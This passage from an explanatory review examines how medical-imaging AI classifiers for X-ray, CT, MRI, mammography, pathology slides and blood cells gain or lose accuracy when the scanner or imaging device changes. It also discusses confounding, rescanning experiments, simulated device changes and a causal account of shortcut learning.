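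Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, examined this possibility in 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, taken on 12 devices from four manufacturers. They used a network already trained on everyday photographs to convert each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, which they condensed to ten. Simple statistical models used those ten numbers to predict facts about the X-ray. The models distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly (AUC 1.00) but detected fractures only moderately well (0.78). Data on how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner and the date, predicted fractures better than the image did (0.89).

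To test whether the fracture model depended on such information, the team compared the 207 fracture images in its test set with about as many images without a fracture, chosen in four ways.

| How the team chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

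With all of these matched, the model did no better than chance. It had predicted fractures from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them, rather than from the break in the bone. The table does not show how much of this came from the scanner, because the last step matched 14 hospital variables at once. The step before it, which matched patients on symptoms, also happened to make fractures equally common on the two most-used scanners, probably because the hospital sent different kinds of patients to each.

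The model was also a weak fracture detector by design. The team shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and kept only ten numbers from it, so a fine fracture line could easily disappear. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with a stronger hip-fracture network from Adelaide, which first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. This test was easier to pass, because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on and those variables were less closely linked to fractures. Still, the result suggests that a classifier may rely less on scanner differences when it can detect the fracture clearly.

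### How large the losses are in recent studies

External validation is still uncommon. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies since 2022 that tested diagnostic AI for CT or MRI on both internal and external data. They excluded 211 of 318 abstracts for lack of external validation, and only six studies qualified. The median loss of AUC on external data was about 0.03. An earlier review they cite found that 81% of 86 radiology algorithms performed worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Small losses therefore seem to be usual, though large ones also seem fairly common.

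Specificity rose in two of the review's six studies, although the review describes performance on outside patients as consistently lower. The largest fall was in a program that detects neck fractures on CT, whose specificity dropped from 94% to 70% while its sensitivity stayed at about 85%. A shifted decision threshold alone would have raised sensitivity as specificity fell, so the program was probably also worse at distinguishing fractured from healthy spines in the outside patients. These patients were elderly, and their age may explain the Drop just as well as a difference in scanners. The test also included only 50 people without a fracture. Some of the six studies mentioned different scanners, but the review could not measure their effect separately.

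Classifiers of eye photographs showed larger losses. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five common types of network to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on each of three public datasets (ACRIMA, ORIGA and RIM-ONE DL). They repeated the training three times with different random choices. The average AUC fell from 0.913 on new images from the training dataset to 0.702 on the other two, and every type of network lost at least 0.179.

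The thresholds transferred badly too. Average specificity fell from 87% to 51%, and average sensitivity from 83% to 73%. Networks trained on ACRIMA flagged about four fifths of the healthy eyes in RIM-ONE DL as glaucomatous, but one type of ACRIMA network missed half of the glaucoma cases in ORIGA. The direction of the error depended on the pair of datasets. Some of the error came from how the team set the thresholds. Most of the ACRIMA networks separated the images reserved for tuning perfectly, which meant that many thresholds worked equally well on those images and the choice among them was arbitrary.

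Rahman and colleagues then reset each threshold using 10% of the new dataset, or 48 to 70 labelled images. Specificity rose to 67%, but sensitivity fell to 61%. The average of the two improved by only 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and using 30% of the images helped little more. These networks had mostly lost discrimination, and changing the threshold cannot restore it.

It is hard to say how much of this the cameras caused, because the datasets also differ in how tightly the pictures are cropped, labelling rules and the share of glaucoma cases (56% in ACRIMA, 26% in ORIGA). The AUC of 0.998 within ACRIMA may be too high, because the dataset does not identify patients and one person's eyes could be split between the training and test sets. Leaving ACRIMA out entirely reduces the average loss from 0.211 to 0.133.

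One of the team's experiments suggests that the appearance of the images explains part of the loss. Adjusting the colour and brightness of every picture to the training set's average raised the AUC on other datasets from 0.702 to 0.755, recovering about a quarter of the loss, and barely changed performance on the original dataset. Cameras are one source of such colour differences, though lighting and the patients' eyes could also contribute.

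A fourth dataset, G1020, shows how a labelling problem could be mistaken for a camera problem. All the networks performed at chance level on it, with an average AUC of 0.493. Unfamiliar images alone don't explain this, because networks trained on G1020 itself reached only 0.523. Glaucoma normally enlarges the cup, a hollow in the head of the optic nerve, but in G1020 the cup's relative size barely differed between eyes labelled healthy and eyes labelled diseased. The labels may rest on information that the photographs don't show or that the team's cropping removed.

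### Results broken down by manufacturer

Some studies report results separately for each manufacturer, and several found little difference. *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* describes a program that recognises the type of an MRI scan. Its accuracy was 85.7% on GE scanners, 84.4% on Philips and 85.5% on Siemens, with at least 537 cases from each. Accuracy was 77.3% on Toshiba scanners, but from only 22 cases. Sorting scans by type may depend less than diagnosis does on the fine detail that scanners alter.

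For pneumonia on chest CT, *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* measured the overlap between a network's outline of the diseased lung and a reference outline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap was 0.83 for GE and Siemens scanners and 0.85 for Philips. The study attributes this consistency to its preprocessing, which put all scans on the same grid and brightness scale. CT is well suited to this because its brightness values have a physical unit, unlike those of ordinary MRI. However, the groups were small, and the study describes the result as preliminary.

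*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared AI as the second reader with ordinary human double reading in 45,602 women. It found no notable differences between the two when results were split by X-ray manufacturer. On Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, but that estimate is based on only 35 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from 14.3 points lower to no difference. The human first reader and arbitration could also hide some errors that the AI would make alone.

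A stable result across manufacturers doesn't show how a classifier would perform on a machine missing from its training data. Hickman and colleagues tested this directly with their classifiers for dense breast tissue. The network trained only on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images but 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two manufacturers' images. The network trained only on Hologic images failed on GE images, as described earlier, so the failure occurred in both directions. The GE network's high AUC on GE images rules out the simplest patient-based explanation, that the women examined on GE machines were harder to classify. Random variation in training can't explain the losses either, because five more networks, each trained on Hologic images from a separate group of women, all had AUCs between 0.974 and 0.982 on the Hologic test set.

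One remaining doubt is that the women examined on Siemens machines were older and had thinner, denser breasts than the others. Another is that the labels came from commercial software that calculated breast density from the images, so the machine may have influenced the label as well as the image.

### A software update measured in the same women

Comparing results before and after an update to the same machine avoids many of these problems, particularly if each patient is measured with both versions. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, had measurements from both versions for 385 women with a breast lump. They used shear wave elastography, a form of ultrasound that estimates a lump's stiffness from the speed of waves passing through it. The new software could report a wider range of speeds, and the average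 first measurement rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. The team had trained its models to recognise cancer using measurements taken with the old software from 1,288 other women.

| Model | AUC, old software | AUC, new software |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (combined decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (regression with bends in the line) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

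Two models improved and one got worse, although all three relied mainly on the woman's age and the first speed measurement. The women were the same, so differences between patients cannot explain these changes. The logistic regression also balanced cancers found against false alarms better at most thresholds between 0.19 and 0.89, so its improvement did not depend on choosing a new threshold. A fourth model gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

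The new software distinguishes benign from malignant lumps better, which gives any model a chance to improve. The average speed in the training data, 4.02, may also have mattered. In the new clinic, the old software's readings were further below that average than the new software's were above it, so the update did not clearly make the data less familiar. It is unclear why MARS did worse, and the evidence that it did is fairly weak (p = 0.045). The models received a few numbers for each woman and no pixels, so their results are little evidence of how an image network would respond. But they do show that an update can help one model and harm another, whereas the Scottish upgrade involved a single AI and so could show only harm.

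Networks that analyze images can differ in the same way. *Automatic segmentation of liver structures in multi-phase MRI* tested three networks on 47 scans from two 1.5 T Siemens models, after the main work on a 3 T Siemens scanner. One network's overlap with the reference outline of the liver veins fell from 0.65 to 0.51, while another still reached 0.83 on the new scanners. All the networks received the same scans, so a clinic could not have predicted each network's result from the scanners alone.

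### What matching and stratifying by device can recover

Hospitals already hold many images from different machines, and researchers can partly separate the effects of the scanner from those of the patients when they analyse them. Stratifying means calculating results separately within groups of similar patients. In the two-hospital example, it would give a specificity of 95% for younger people and 85% for older people on both scanners, and the apparent scanner effect would vanish. Matching selects similar patients from each scanner's group, and regression adjusts for the differences mathematically. The adjustment that left the Swiss programme's Philips scores about ten points lower was a regression.

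These methods need some overlap between devices and hospitals. If every GE image comes from one hospital and every Siemens image from another, no calculation can separate the effect of the machine from that of the hospital. Each Swiss site used one machine at a time, so Blum and colleagues could not fully separate the machine's effect from other differences between sites, such as how staff positioned the women. A site that changes its machine, as one Swiss site did during the study, provides better evidence because most of its staff and patients stay the same.

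Researchers also cannot adjust for information that nobody recorded. In the hip study, matching on age and sex changed almost nothing, and the model's dependence on other information appeared only after the team also matched on pain, falls and hospital variables. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public radiology datasets of the time did not include acquisition settings. Matching also does not fix inconsistent labels. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used. Pairing patients by age or scanner would not remove that difference.

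Close matching also changes the group under study. The hip team began with 5,970 test images from 11 scanners and ended with 411 images from six, while the average age rose from 61 to 74, so the result applies to that older group. Matching on the scanner shows whether a model used familiar scanners as clues to the diagnosis, but not how it would perform on an unfamiliar one, which a clinic buying a new machine would want to know.

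Finally, a test needs enough patients with the disease on each device. *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification* trained models on CT scans from 42 patients examined on GE machines and tested them on 13 examined on Siemens machines. The AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.88 depending on the model, so the result was inconclusive. In breast screening, a test needs about 200 cancers per device to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. At the Swiss rate of about five cancers per 1,000 examinations, that requires roughly 39,000 examinations per device, but the Philips group had 5,764.

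## Experiments that isolate the effect of the device

Researchers can avoid unrecorded differences between patients by scanning the same specimen on several devices, which is easiest in pathology. A glass slide holds a thin slice of tissue that a laboratory has already fixed and stained, so if one slide gets different scores on two scanners, the patient, the disease and the staining cannot be the reason. Scanning does not damage the tissue, so a team can rescan hundreds of slides. A second mammogram would expose a woman to more X-rays, and her breast would never be in quite the same position. MRI involves no X-rays, but participants must come back for every repeat scan, and Warrington and colleagues had only 20 volunteers.

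### One slide, several scanners

The results of these experiments can look reassuring. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a classifier that estimates from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the gene EGFR, which affects the choice of drug. EAGLE is built on a foundation model, a large network trained on a great many images to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. A smaller network turns the features into a score. The researchers trained EAGLE on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which uses Aperio scanners, then tested it on slides from Mount Sinai that they scanned on three machines.

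| Scanner | Slides | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Philips Ultrafast | 294 | 0.870 |
| Aperio | 241 | 0.877 |
| Pramana | 259 | 0.884 |

(The methods name the Aperio model as the GT450, but one sentence in the results calls it the AT2.)

Scores for individual slides agreed less closely across scanners than the AUCs did. For the 224 slides with images from all three machines, scores correlated at 0.935 between Aperio and Pramana, 0.828 between Philips and Aperio, and 0.832 between Philips and Pramana. At a correlation of 0.83, a linear fit to one scanner's scores leaves about 31% of the variance in the other's unexplained. The AUC can stay the same because slides that move up the ranking offset slides that move down.

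How much the differences matter depends on the thresholds, though Campanella and colleagues treat the correlations as evidence of robustness. In their proposed workflow, a patient skips a rapid laboratory test if the EAGLE score is very low or very high. For one version, they used slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering to set the thresholds at 0.038 and 0.995. Neither the AUC nor the correlation shows how many Mount Sinai patients would cross a threshold if the hospital changed its scanner.

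Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, also examined the decisions. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines: a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40, a Philips and two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model. They compared 13 pathology foundation models and one network trained on everyday photographs. They left all 14 unchanged and trained only a small network on top of each, using a public collection of slides from more than 40 sites. The tasks were to predict the tumour's grade and whether it had each of three markers that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2).

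The team first averaged the features over each slide, then used a slide's features from one scanner to search for the most similar slide among the images from another. The best match should be the same slide. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips, the search succeeded for 81.8% of slides with a model called CONCHv1.5 and 25.8% with Phikon-v2, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. Between the two Hamamatsu machines, it succeeded for nearly every slide with every model, so ordinary variation from one scan to the next does not explain the failures.

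A small distance between two scans of the same slide is not enough to show robustness. The network trained on photographs had the smallest distances, but it placed all slides close together and often matched a scan with one from a different slide. It also performed poorly on the diagnostic tasks.

AUCs were mostly similar across the five scanners, though tumour grading was consistently a little worse on the Ocus20. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* also reports that the average AUCs of two foundation models differed by less than 0.01 between a 3DHistech and a Hamamatsu scanner.

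Decisions were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement between scanners with Fleiss' kappa, κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every patient gets the same result on every scanner. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 predicting HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 predicting ER.

A kappa of 0.4 is worse than it may sound. HER2 was positive in 8.8% of the Stockholm tumours. If a classifier called that share of slides positive on every scanner, two scanners would agree on 84% of slides by chance, and a kappa of 0.4 would mean 90% agreement. Even so, more than half of the slides called positive on one scanner would be called negative on another.

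The predicted probabilities also differed systematically between most pairs of scanners, although they matched almost exactly between the two Hamamatsu machines. Thiringer and colleagues describe this as a calibration problem, though they compared the probabilities with each other and not with how often the predictions were correct. Still, if the same slides get systematically different probabilities on two machines, the two sets cannot both be well calibrated.

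Larger and newer foundation models were not reliably more stable. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which learned from captions as well as images, did best in most comparisons but were not among the most accurate at the diagnostic tasks. Thiringer and colleagues suggest that the variety of the two models' training images may have helped, though the study can't separate this from the effect of the captions.

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues at Lunit, the company behind the mammography product described earlier, found similar instability in lung cancer. They scanned 323 specimens on six machines and used five foundation models to predict EGFR mutations. For each specimen in the test set, they divided the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs across scanners by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio averaged 0.32 to 0.45, depending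 on the model. One scanner also imaged the slides at two magnifications, and changing that setting alone gave ratios of 0.12 to 0.17.

It is hard to tell from these ratios how many decisions would be wrong. The outputs were log-odds, which are close to zero when the classifier is undecided, and dividing by a number close to zero makes a small change look large. Prov-GigaPath, the foundation model inside EAGLE, had the highest ratio, but that figure doesn't apply to EAGLE because Campanella and colleagues had trained the model further for their task.

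*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* changed the scanner used for training. The team used three machines to scan slides from eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses, mostly sarcomas and tumours that resemble them. For each foundation model, they trained one classifier per scanner and tested all three on Aperio images. CONCHv1.5 became noticeably less accurate when the training images came from a Hamamatsu or 3DHistech machine, although it had been one of the most stable models in the Stockholm study. The second version of UNI lost little accuracy, but its features had been among the least stable in the Stockholm study. The two studies used different tumours and measured different things, so a clinic can't assume that a model's rank in either one will apply to its own task.

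Changing the scanner seems to affect some tasks very little. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* tested a tumour-outlining network on one group of slides scanned on five machines. The network's average overlap with the reference outline was between 82.9% and 84.6% on every machine. Outlining a tumour may depend more than predicting a mutation does on broad tissue structure, which changes little between scanners.

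Rescanning leaves a few things uncontrolled. At Mount Sinai, 53 slides have no Aperio image and 35 have no Pramana image because of technical problems, so the score comparison excludes slides that a scanner could not handle. Software may also cut the tissue into tiles at slightly different places on each scan. SCORPION, a collection of 480 tissue samples scanned on five machines, avoids this by aligning the images (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). A slide from an unfamiliar laboratory is still unfamiliar on every scanner, so a device may reduce performance only in combination with that laboratory's staining. These studies also did not ask pathologists to read the same slides from each scanner, so they do not show whether human readers would have done better than AI.

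### Why scores can move while the AUC stays the same

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* used the foundation model H-Optimus-0 to calculate features for images of tissue with the same stain from several scanners, then plotted the features in two dimensions. Each scanner's points formed a cloud of much the same shape, but in a different place. Each scanner seemed to add roughly the same amount to the features of all its tiles.

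A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so its score is w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a constant. If a scanner added exactly the same list d to every slide's features, the score would become w·x + b + w·d. Every slide's score would move by the same amount, w·d, so the AUC would stay the same, as with the device that adds 0.5 to every score in the worked example near the start.

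A fixed addition can do more harm when there are more than two possible diagnoses. Each diagnosis has its own weights, so adding the same d may raise the score for one and lower it for another, and some patients then get the wrong diagnosis.

The account is probably incomplete. H-Optimus-0 produces 1,536 features, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences among them. A fixed addition to the features also would not lower a linear classifier's AUC, so the weaker grading on the Ocus20 suggests that some useful detail was lost or distorted as well. The Ocus20 has a lower maximum magnification than the other scanners, but Thiringer and colleagues had brought all the images to the same pixel size, so magnification may not fully explain the weaker grading.

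### Different specimens on each device

When rescanning isn't practical, researchers can compare balanced groups of different people or specimens. In an early example, *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (Glocker, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) used brain MRI scans of 592 people from two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank. Each study supplied 296 people, matched by age and sex, and all were presumed healthy. Both studies used 3 T Siemens scanners with similar settings, but the scanner models differed.

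The team removed the skull from the images, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains and put the brightness on a common scale. The differences between the two sets were then hard to see by eye, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, still correctly identified which study 97% of the scans came from. When it received only maps of the brain's grey matter, it was still right for 80% to 97% of the scans, depending on how the team had made the maps.

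Glocker and colleagues then trained random forests to tell men's brains from women's, once with the brains at their natural size and once after stretching them all to a common size.

| Training scans | Test scans | Accuracy, natural size | Accuracy, common size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cam-CAN | Cam-CAN | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| UK Biobank | Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |
| UK Biobank | UK Biobank | 84.5% | 81.1% |
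| Cam-CAN | UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | Same mixture | 94.6% | 99.0% |

The last row shows a shortcut, since a classifier can recognise the study and infer the sex from it. The other rows suggest that a change of scanner does most harm when the classifier has to rely on subtler differences than brain size. Men have larger brains on average, and size looks much the same on any scanner. Without that cue, the classifier's loss on Cam-CAN scans when it was trained on the other study grew from 3 percentage points to 16. The hip-fracture results from Adelaide fit this pattern.

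The scanner is the most likely source of the observed differences, but this is unproven because the two studies recruited their volunteers separately, and the groups may have differed in health or education.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, applied the same idea to white blood cells. They used four public image collections, each made with different equipment, and 15 encoders (networks that turn an image into features). Some encoders were trained on images of blood cells, some on tissue slides and some on general images.

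For 11 of the encoders, they tested whether the features reveal which collection an image came from. They took 79 images of each of five cell types from each collection, so that the collections could not be distinguished by their mix of cells. A linear classifier then identified the collection with an average accuracy of 99.7%, compared with 25% for guessing, but averaged only 89.1% for the cell type. Even among cells of a single type, its accuracy in identifying the collection was 99.0%.

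Sharma and Tapadiva describe this as reading the scanner from the features, but the collections also came from different laboratories, which stained and prepared the blood differently. Balancing the cell types rules out cell type as an explanation, but not staining or preparation. The results therefore show the effect of the whole imaging process, of which the device is one part.

To measure the loss in performance, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each encoder on a collection called Acevedo and tested it on the other three collections. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, and gives each cell type equal weight. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the scores for five of the encoders and the average of all 15.

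| Encoder | Learned from | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | Blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| DINOv2-B | General images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Average of 15 | | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

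DinoBloom-L was the best encoder on Acevedo but came tenth on MLL23, even though its training had included images from all three other collections. An encoder's earlier exposure to a device therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier built on it will work on that device's images. The average expected calibration error rose from 0.004 on Acevedo to 0.35 on the other collections, so the classifiers often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

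The error rate varied by cell type. With a smaller version of DinoBloom, the classifier recognised only 16% of the lymphocytes in MLL23 and misclassified 57% as neutrophils, whereas with DINOv2-B it recognised 82%.

Sharma and Tapadiva found no relationship between how clearly an encoder's features reveal the scanner and how fragile the encoder is (a rank correlation of −0.09). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the scanner could be read almost perfectly from all 11 encoders, so they hardly differed on that measure. But the finding does mean that a clinic can't use this test to choose among such encoders.

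Brain MRI studies give two more reasons for caution with such tests. According to the title of *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), the scanning site can be read from an encoder before it is pre-trained, so the ability to read it need not be a result of pre-training. A classifier's failure to recognise the site can also mislead. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) describes classifiers trained to recognise the site from unaltered scans. Their balanced accuracy fell from 0.92 to between 0.33 and 0.45 when the scans were altered by methods meant to remove scanner differences, yet the site was still recognisable from the altered images. Blurring the images could also make such a classifier fail.

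A better test is to remove the scanner information and measure how performance changes. Sharma and Tapadiva found the three directions in the features that best separated the four collections, deleted them, and retrained the classifiers on Acevedo. Average macro-F1 on the other collections rose by 0.063 without any loss on Acevedo. The classifiers had therefore relied partly on information tied to the collection. The gain reached 0.145 for one general encoder but was at most 0.05 for the DinoBloom family, whose errors must have had other causes as well.

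Another experiment re-standardised the features to correct for any shift caused by a new device, without using new labels. Standardising normally means subtracting each feature's mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. The experiment used the mean and standard deviation of the new images instead. This worked when the cell types were fairly balanced, but it made the results worse when the batch resembled real blood, in which neutrophils predominate. The mean then mostly describes neutrophils, so subtracting it removes part of what distinguishes them from other cells.

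To solve this, they first used the existing classifier to predict each cell's type. They then averaged the features within each predicted type and took the mean of those averages, so that a rare type counted as much as a common one. They tested this on three collections with six mixtures of cell types. Macro-F1, averaged over the encoders, improved in all 18 combinations, by a mean of 0.059, though individual encoders did worse in 29 of 270 cases. With the true cell types instead of the predicted ones, the mean gain would have been 0.098.

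The gain of 0.059 recovers roughly a tenth of the average loss outside Acevedo, which is about 0.52 in the table. Calibration error also remained high, at 0.29.

The MIDOG challenges, public pathology competitions in detecting dividing cells, likewise use different tumours for different scanners. The first, in 2021, used only breast cancers, and its test set included scanners absent from training. Later rounds added other tumours and species, which made the test broader but less specific to the scanner. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduces PathoROB, a newer benchmark that also measures the combined effect of laboratory procedures and scanners. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it covers 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres, and the models remained sensitive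 to differences unrelated to biology.

### Simulated changes of device

A clinic that has no matched images from its new machine can try to imitate them, usually by altering the brightness, contrast or sharpness of existing images, and then check whether the classifier still works. This can give false reassurance because developers often train classifiers on images altered in the same ways. In the blood-cell study, artificial stain changes hardly affected DinoBloom, but it failed on real images from other equipment.

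Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, instead generate an estimate of how the same patient would have looked on another scanner. The method has five steps:

1. The team trains a generator on images from several scanners, telling it which scanner made each image. One half of the generator compresses an image into a code, and the other half rebuilds the image from the code and the name of the scanner.
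2. The generator receives a real image from scanner A and calculates its code. Because the scanner's name is supplied separately, the code should mainly describe the patient.
3. The team keeps the code and changes the name from A to B.
4. The generator rebuilds the image, ideally with the same anatomy but the appearance that scanner B would give it.
5. The team runs the classifier on the real and generated images and takes the change in performance as a forecast of what would happen on scanner B.

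If z is the code for image x and s is the scanner that took it, the generator learns to rebuild x from (z, s). It then produces the simulated image from (z, s′), where s′ is a different scanner.

The team checked the forecasts against real images from the other scanner. For chest X-rays, it trained pneumonia classifiers on images from either Philips or IDC machines and tested them on the other make. It selected the real test images so that pneumonia and age groups were equally common in both sets. Three types of network, three random starts and two directions gave 18 comparisons. For mammography, it trained nine classifiers to sort breasts into four density categories using images from the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, then tested them on images from three other machines, which gave 27 comparisons.

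The correlation between forecast and real changes was 0.93 for chest X-rays, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple alterations. For mammography, the correlation was 0.69, also higher than for any simple alteration. The next table shows the average size of the forecasting error, measured in average precision for chest X-rays and in AUC for mammography. Average precision summarises the share of positive calls that are correct across all thresholds.

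| Test | X-ray, to IDC | X-ray, to Philips | Mammography, to Senograph 2000D | Mammography, to Lorad Selenia | Mammography, to Clearview CSm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Contrast | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Gamma (mid-tones) | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Sharpness | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Blur | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
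| Generated scanner | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The generated images gave clearly better forecasts than the simple alterations for the Philips and Clearview machines, but only slightly better ones for the Senograph 2000D, because they greatly underestimated the loss there. The simple alterations had a fixed strength, and a different strength might have suited some scanners better.

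The correlation of 0.93 makes the method look more precise than it is. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, and the method forecast both directions correctly. Two well-separated groups of points produce a high correlation even if the forecasts within each group are poor. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of results, was only 0.49. A method that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the nine classifiers in each at random would average a tau of 81/153, or 0.53. The chest X-ray results therefore show that the method can forecast whether a scanner will help or harm performance, but give little sign that it can tell which classifier will handle the new scanner best.

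The method also needs images from the new scanner. Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from every scanner in the test, including the target, but not on images from the test patients or on any diagnoses. The method could help a clinic that has a stock of unlabelled images from a machine, but it can't predict the effect of a machine or software version that nobody has images from.

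A generator may also change more than the scanner. If a hospital used one machine mainly for sicker patients, the generator might learn to add signs of illness along with that machine's contrast. Stammel and colleagues say only that the method largely preserves anatomy, and leave a review of the images by radiologists to future work. They also did not measure results at a fixed threshold, so their experiments do not show whether the method would have predicted the jump in recalls in Grampian.

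## Why training on one device leaves performance on another undetermined

A developer can train a classifier on images from one device, test it on thousands of new patients scanned on the same device, and still not know how it will perform on another. Training and testing both measure its errors only on images from the first device, so a larger test on that device would not help.

### What training controls

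Disease changes the anatomy, and the image depends on both the anatomy and the device. We can write the image as X = g(Z, D) + noise, where Z is the anatomy, D is the device and g is the whole imaging process. In a causal graph, arrows run from the diagnosis Y to Z to X, and a separate arrow runs from D to X. *DBSegment* (2021), a brain MRI study, draws a more detailed graph that divides the device into manufacturer, field strength, scanning protocol and use of a contrast agent, each of which can change the image.

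Castro and colleagues note that leaving out an arrow is also a strong assumption. The graph above has no link between D and Y, which means that sick and healthy patients are equally likely to go to each device. It also has no arrow from the image to the label. Castro and colleagues suggest checking this second assumption by asking whether editing the image could change the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, but a radiologist's outline drawn on the image might change. In the *DBSegment* study, software produced the reference outlines from the scans, so a change of scanner could alter the reference as well as the image.

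Training chooses the network f that minimizes the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), over n training images. If all the images come from device A, this sum doesn't include the network's output for any image from device B. Two networks could therefore have the same training loss, and the same results in a test on new patients imaged on A, because they agree on every image from A, yet disagree on every image from B.

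A small example shows what can happen to the part of a network that training doesn't control. Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures bright specks and x₂ measures graininess, and x₂ is always 0 on device A. Training changes w₂ by an amount proportional to x₂, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. On device B, x₂ is always 1, and every score moves by w₂. If w₂ started at 0.5, the clinic gets the flood of false alarms from the worked example near the start, and if it started at −0.5, the clinic misses cancers instead. The code and the training images are the same in both cases. (Some training methods shrink unused weights towards zero, which would reduce the problem here.)

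Castro and colleagues note that if nothing limits how training and clinical images may differ, a classifier can perform arbitrarily poorly in the clinic. But edges, shapes and textures look broadly similar on most real devices, and many classifiers lose only a few hundredths of AUC at a new hospital. Performance can even improve, as Stammel and colleagues found on IDC X-ray machines. A classifier trained on one device may therefore work well on another, but its training does not guarantee this.

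The argument also applies to any learner, including a radiologist who has only seen one machine's images, so it can't by itself explain why the readers in Grampian and at Moorfields did better than the AI. The explanation has to involve what else the readers had learned, or how people see.

### Shifted features, lost cues and shortcuts

A new device can cause errors in three main ways. In the simplest, the image still shows the sign of disease and the network still responds to it, but the device's brightness, noise or sharpness also changes the network's features. The result is the displaced threshold described earlier, and sometimes the network also becomes less able to tell diseased images from healthy ones.

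Alternatively, the cue itself may be missing or look different. If two different anatomies, z₁ and z₂, produce the same image on device B, no classifier or radiologist can tell them apart. This would happen with a detector too coarse to show calcium specks. If the cue only looks different, a retrained network or an experienced reader can still use it. This was probably the case with the Spectralis scans at Moorfields, since the specialists read them well and retraining removed most of the system's errors.

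The network may also have used the device as a shortcut, which is possible only if device and disease are linked in the training data. Suppose a hospital images 90% of its sick patients and 10% of its healthy ones on machine A, and everyone else on machine B. The rule "machine A means sick" is then right for 90% of patients without using any anatomy. At another hospital that images 10% of its sick patients and 90% of its healthy ones on machine A, the same rule is right for only 10%. Mount Sinai had such a link between its X-ray machines and pneumonia.

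A network would normally combine the shortcut with a real sign of disease. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the real sign follows N(0,1) in healthy patients and N(2,1) in sick ones. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the best threshold for the sign alone is 1. Knowing which machine was used changes the odds of disease by a factor of nine, so the most accurate rule for the training hospital lowers the threshold to about −0.1 on machine A and raises it to about 2.1 on machine B.

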